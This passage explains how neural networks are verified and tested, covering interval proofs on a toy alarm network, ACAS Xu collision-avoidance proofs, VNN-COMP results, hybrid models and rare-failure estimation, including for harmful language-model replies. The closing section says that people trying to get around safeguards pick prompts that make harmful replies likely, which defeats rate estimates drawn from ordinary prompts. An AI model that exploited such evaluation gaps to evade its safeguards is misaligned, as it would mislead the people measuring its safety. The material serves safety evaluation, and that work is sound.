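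| 6.125 to 6.25 | above 95 | alarm or silence |

The last box contains the edge of the faulty region at 6.2. Ten more halvings would narrow the uncertain strip to about 0.0001. If the engineer stops earlier and labels the strip "alarm or silence", the description is still sound. Almost any random sample would miss a faulty region a thousand times smaller, but the first proof would still fail, and about ten extra halvings in each direction would isolate the region.

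Dathathri, Gao and Murray (2019), in *Inverse Abstraction of Neural Networks Using Symbolic Interpolation*, apply refinement backwards, from an output through the layers to the inputs that cause it. Their method returns an outer description, which contains every such input and perhaps some others, and an inner description, which contains only such inputs. For the alarm network, any outer description of "silence" would include the faulty region, but it could still be vague, for example "silence is possible whenever pressure is at least 6.0".

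The method was demonstrated on a network with two layers of 10 neurons that predicts which quarter of a square a point lies in. The network was right on 99.65% of test points. The outer and inner descriptions of its third quarter were close to each other, and both had edges in the wrong place, which exposed areas that the network misclassifies. Working through one layer at a time keeps the proofs small, because in the worst case the computation they need grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

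### Networks that steer aircraft apart

The US Federal Aviation Administration is developing ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It takes the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft and gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. The original design stored the score of each advisory in a very large table. Engineers trained 45 small networks to replace it, one for each combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft are at the same altitude. Each network has five inputs and 300 neurons in six layers.

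These networks became the standard test for verifiers after Katz and colleagues used them in 2017 to demonstrate a verifier called Reluplex. Gopinath and colleagues report that Reluplex took 31 minutes to prove one statement about a single network and five hours to prove another. After 12 hours, it still had not proved a third, that the network gives "clear of conflict" whenever an intruder on certain headings is at least 12,000 feet away.

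They made such proofs faster by splitting them in two. They first proved that a pattern in the fifth layer guarantees "clear of conflict", and then that the inputs in question produce this pattern. This cut the 31-minute proof to seven minutes. For the unproved statement, no single pattern covered all the inputs, so they ran many smaller proofs in parallel, the longest of which took 2 hours and 10 minutes.

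A proved rule may cover very little of the input space. The fifth-layer pattern held for 109,417 of the 384,221 sample inputs, or 28%. When the researchers broke part of it down into regions of the input space, they obtained 3,600 proved regions from 5,532 sample inputs, at about a minute per proof. They also turned some regions into readable boxes. One box gives "clear of conflict" for a distance of 31,900 to 37,976 feet, a range of angles, and a speed of 414.3 to 506.86 for the aircraft itself. But it fixes the intruder's heading at −2.83 and its speed at exactly 300, so the guarantee does not extend to an intruder with a speed of 301. Experts on the system judged several of these rules to be valid and new to them.

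### What passed and what failed

Proofs about neural networks that were once research results now appear in software manuals. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, a worked example from the 2026 release of MATLAB, checks ten requirements. The program divides the permitted inputs into boxes and tries to prove that the network gives the same output throughout each box. It then searches the unproved boxes for counterexamples and halves the boxes that remain unresolved.

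| Requirement | Networks | Proved | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays above a fixed limit | 45 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" is never the lowest-ranked advisory | 45 | 4 | 39 | 2 |
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 45 | 42 | 3 | 0 |
| Intruder straight ahead and flying away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 45 | 42 | 3 | 0 |
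| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Four situations that each call for one particular advisory | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The 12,000-foot statement that defeated Reluplex is among the four in the last row.

The first two requirements cover the same inputs, those in which the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away with a speed of at most 60 and the drone's speed is at least 1,145. An engineer who checked only the first requirement would prove it for all 45 networks. Yet 39 of those networks rank "clear of conflict" last for at least one of these inputs, and so advise a turn to avoid a slow aircraft more than ten miles away. The proofs of the first requirement are still correct, because they concern only the size of a score, not its rank.

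A violation can also come from a badly chosen requirement. Both requirements about an intruder straight ahead fail in the same three networks, which handle the cases where the aircraft will take longest to reach the same altitude. If the aircraft will stay at different altitudes for a long time, "clear of conflict" may be the right advice. MathWorks notes that the 2017 study applied these requirements to only some of the networks.

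Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* that verification is only as good as the specification. For the alarm network, an engineer could prove that the alarm never sounds when pressure is HIGH and always sounds below 6.0, but neither proof covers the faulty region. To expose the fault, the engineer would have to make a claim about all LOW pressures, which a verifier could then refute.

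### What verifiers can handle now

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a yearly contest between these programs. Seven tools competed on 25 sets of problems, and α,β-CROWN, whose development is led from the University of Illinois, came first. A proof or a valid counterexample earned 10 points, and a wrong answer lost 150. When two tools disagreed, the organisers accepted a claimed violation only if the tool supplied an input that broke the requirement when they ran it through the network. Such an input is easy to check, whereas a faulty proof can be hard to spot.

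The competition's problems still included ACAS Xu, alongside image networks as large as VGG-16, which has 16 layers of weights. But the questions about image networks are often narrow, such as whether any tiny change to one picture alters its label. Geng and colleagues found it impractical to prove that a whole pattern of neurons guarantees a label in VGG-19, a similar network. Several of the competing tools accept transformers, but they may not be able to finish a proof about a large one. For bigger networks, one tool can replace proof with a method that gives only a probabilistic guarantee. Kaulen and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

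Most of these proofs also concern a single output, while an aircraft follows a long series of advisories. One poor advisory may do no harm if the next corrects it, and a series of advisories that are each acceptable may still bring two aircraft together. Sasaki and colleagues report on a separate 2026 competition, ARCH-COMP, in which tools must check the network together with the system it controls. This is closer to what an examiner needs to know, but the tool must also account for every position the aircraft could reach over time.

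### Descriptions that leave some inputs out

When a proof fails or samples are too few, a description can give no answer. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes *hybrid models*, in which a readable part handles one region of the inputs and an opaque model handles the rest. *Coverage* is the share of inputs that the readable part handles. The table shows how coverage and fidelity would change for the alarm network as the engineer adds rules.

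| Rules | Coverage | Fidelity where the rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| Silence if pressure is 7 or more | 30% | 100% |
| The same, plus alarm if pressure is below 6 | 90% | 100% |
| The same, plus alarm if pressure is below 7 and temperature is at most 95 | 99.5% | 100% |
| Silence if pressure is 7 or more, otherwise alarm | 100% | 99.9% |

The description in the third row leaves out half a percent of the chart, and the faulty region makes up a fifth of that part. An engineer who picked readings at random from that part would need to test about 14 for a 95% chance of hitting the fault, compared with about 3,000 from the whole chart. The description in the last row covers that part too, so it can't be used to narrow the search in this way.

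Whether the description covers the faulty region depends on how the engineer decides where to give no answer. If the engineer leaves out every box without a proof, the faulty region is always left out. But if the engineer leaves out only the boxes where samples disagree, the description also covers regions with no samples, as if they were known to be safe.

The gaps are much larger in real networks. Geng and colleagues measured how much of the "weak left" area they could prove for one ACAS Xu network in head-on encounters.

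| How they chose the regions to prove | Share of the area proved |
|---|---|
| Boxes around three sample inputs | 4.2% |
| Neuron patterns from the same three inputs and their surroundings, one for each | 7.6% |
| One neuron pattern common to the three inputs | 10.6% |
| One neuron pattern learned from the whole area | 26.4% |
| The same pattern without the neurons that the proof does not need | 32.4% |

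More than two thirds of the area remains unproved in the best case. The network may well be right there, but the proof provides no evidence of it. The most thorough version of the method does not scale, because it calls the verifier for one neuron after another to find the ones it can drop. The patterns are lists of neurons, and Geng and colleagues leave interpreting those neurons to future work. A person cannot use such a pattern to predict an output without running the network, so the pattern describes little even though it provides a guarantee.

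Gopinath and colleagues used patterns without proofs to speed up a network that reads handwritten digits. If an image matched a known pattern in an early layer, the program gave the answer straight away; otherwise it ran the rest of the network. Patterns with a proof cannot change any answer, but the researchers accepted patterns that were right on at least 98% of the matching images in a validation set of 5,000. This saved 22% of the running time and lowered accuracy from 99.43% to 99.03%, or about 40 more mistakes in every 10,000 images, and nobody knows in advance which images will be affected.

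### Estimating failures too rare to sample

When a network is too large for proofs, an engineer may still be able to estimate how often it fails. Random testing works badly for this because failures can be rare. In the plant that exceeds 95 degrees for only one hour a year, for example, the alarm fails on 1 reading in 438,000.

*Importance sampling* tests dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then corrects for the exaggeration:

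failure rate = average of [ fail(x) × p(x) / q(x) ].

Here fail(x) is 1 if the network fails on input x and 0 otherwise, p(x) is how likely x is in normal operation, and q(x) is how likely it is in the test. Suppose the engineer tests only hot readings. One hour in 8,760 is hot, so each hot reading is 8,760 times as likely in the test as in the plant, and each failure counts as 1/8,760. The pressure is between 6.0 and 6.2 for 2% of the hot hour, so about 20 of 1,000 independent hot readings would fall in the faulty region. The estimate is then 20/1,000 × 1/8,760, or 1 in 438,000. It would vary by chance from one set of 1,000 readings to another, but would usually fall between about 1 in 300,000 and 1 in 800,000.

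The engineer has to suspect heat before running the test. If the alarm also had a fault on cold days, a test of hot readings would miss it and the estimate would be too low, with no sign that anything was wrong. Mixing in some ordinary readings removes this bias in principle, but a rare cold fault would be as hard to find as before.

*Multilevel splitting* needs no such suspicion, but it needs a warning sign that grows as the network approaches failure. The alarm network first computes a score between 0 and 1 and sounds the alarm if the score is, say, at least 0.5. For readings that should cause an alarm, the engineer can write

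P(score < 0.5) = P(score < 0.9) × P(score < 0.7, given that it is < 0.9) × P(score < 0.5, given that it is < 0.7).

If each factor is 1/10, the failure rate is 1 in 1,000, but the engineer never has to estimate a probability smaller than 1 in 10. To estimate the second factor, the engineer takes readings with scores below 0.9, shifts them slightly at random, and keeps the new readings that also score below 0.9. With six steps of 1,000 readings each, the engineer could estimate a rate of one in a million from several thousand runs, or tens of thousands if the shifts have to be small. But if the score stays close to 1 right up to the edge of the faulty region, the engineer can't use the scores outside it to tell which readings are closer to failure.

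A language model's probabilities are a more convenient warning sign, because the model computes one for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of a reply's tokens gives the probability of the whole reply, even if that reply never appears in testing. For example, if a harmful reply to a prompt has five tokens and the model gives each a probability of 10%, the reply has a probability of 1 in 100,000. Finding this takes one calculation, whereas estimating it by sampling would take hundreds of thousands of replies. If people sent the prompt a million times, the model would give the harmful reply about ten times.

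This covers one wording of one reply to one prompt, and a harmful answer can be worded in many other ways. The overall rate also depends on which prompts people send. One way to estimate it is to extrapolate from a sample. Suppose that, out of 10,000 test prompts, the harmful reply has a probability above 1 in a million on 100 prompts, above 1 in 100,000 on 10, and above 1 in 10,000 on 1. If the pattern continues, the probability is above 1 in 100 on 1 prompt in a million. A service with enough users would receive such prompts regularly.

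The forecast fails if the pattern breaks beyond the sample, as it would for a fault with sharp edges like the alarm's. It also assumes that future prompts resemble the test prompts. People trying to get around a model's safeguards choose prompts that produce harmful replies, so the rate among ordinary prompts is a poor guide to how often they will get one. Importance sampling has trouble too, because an engineer can search for prompts that make the reply likely but can't correct for the search without knowing how often users write each of those prompts.

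All of these estimates require a definition of failure that a program can check. In the alarm network the definition is simple, because silence at a LOW pressure is always wrong. For a language model, someone has to decide beforehand which replies count as harmful, and the estimated rate leaves out any kind of harm that nobody thought to include.
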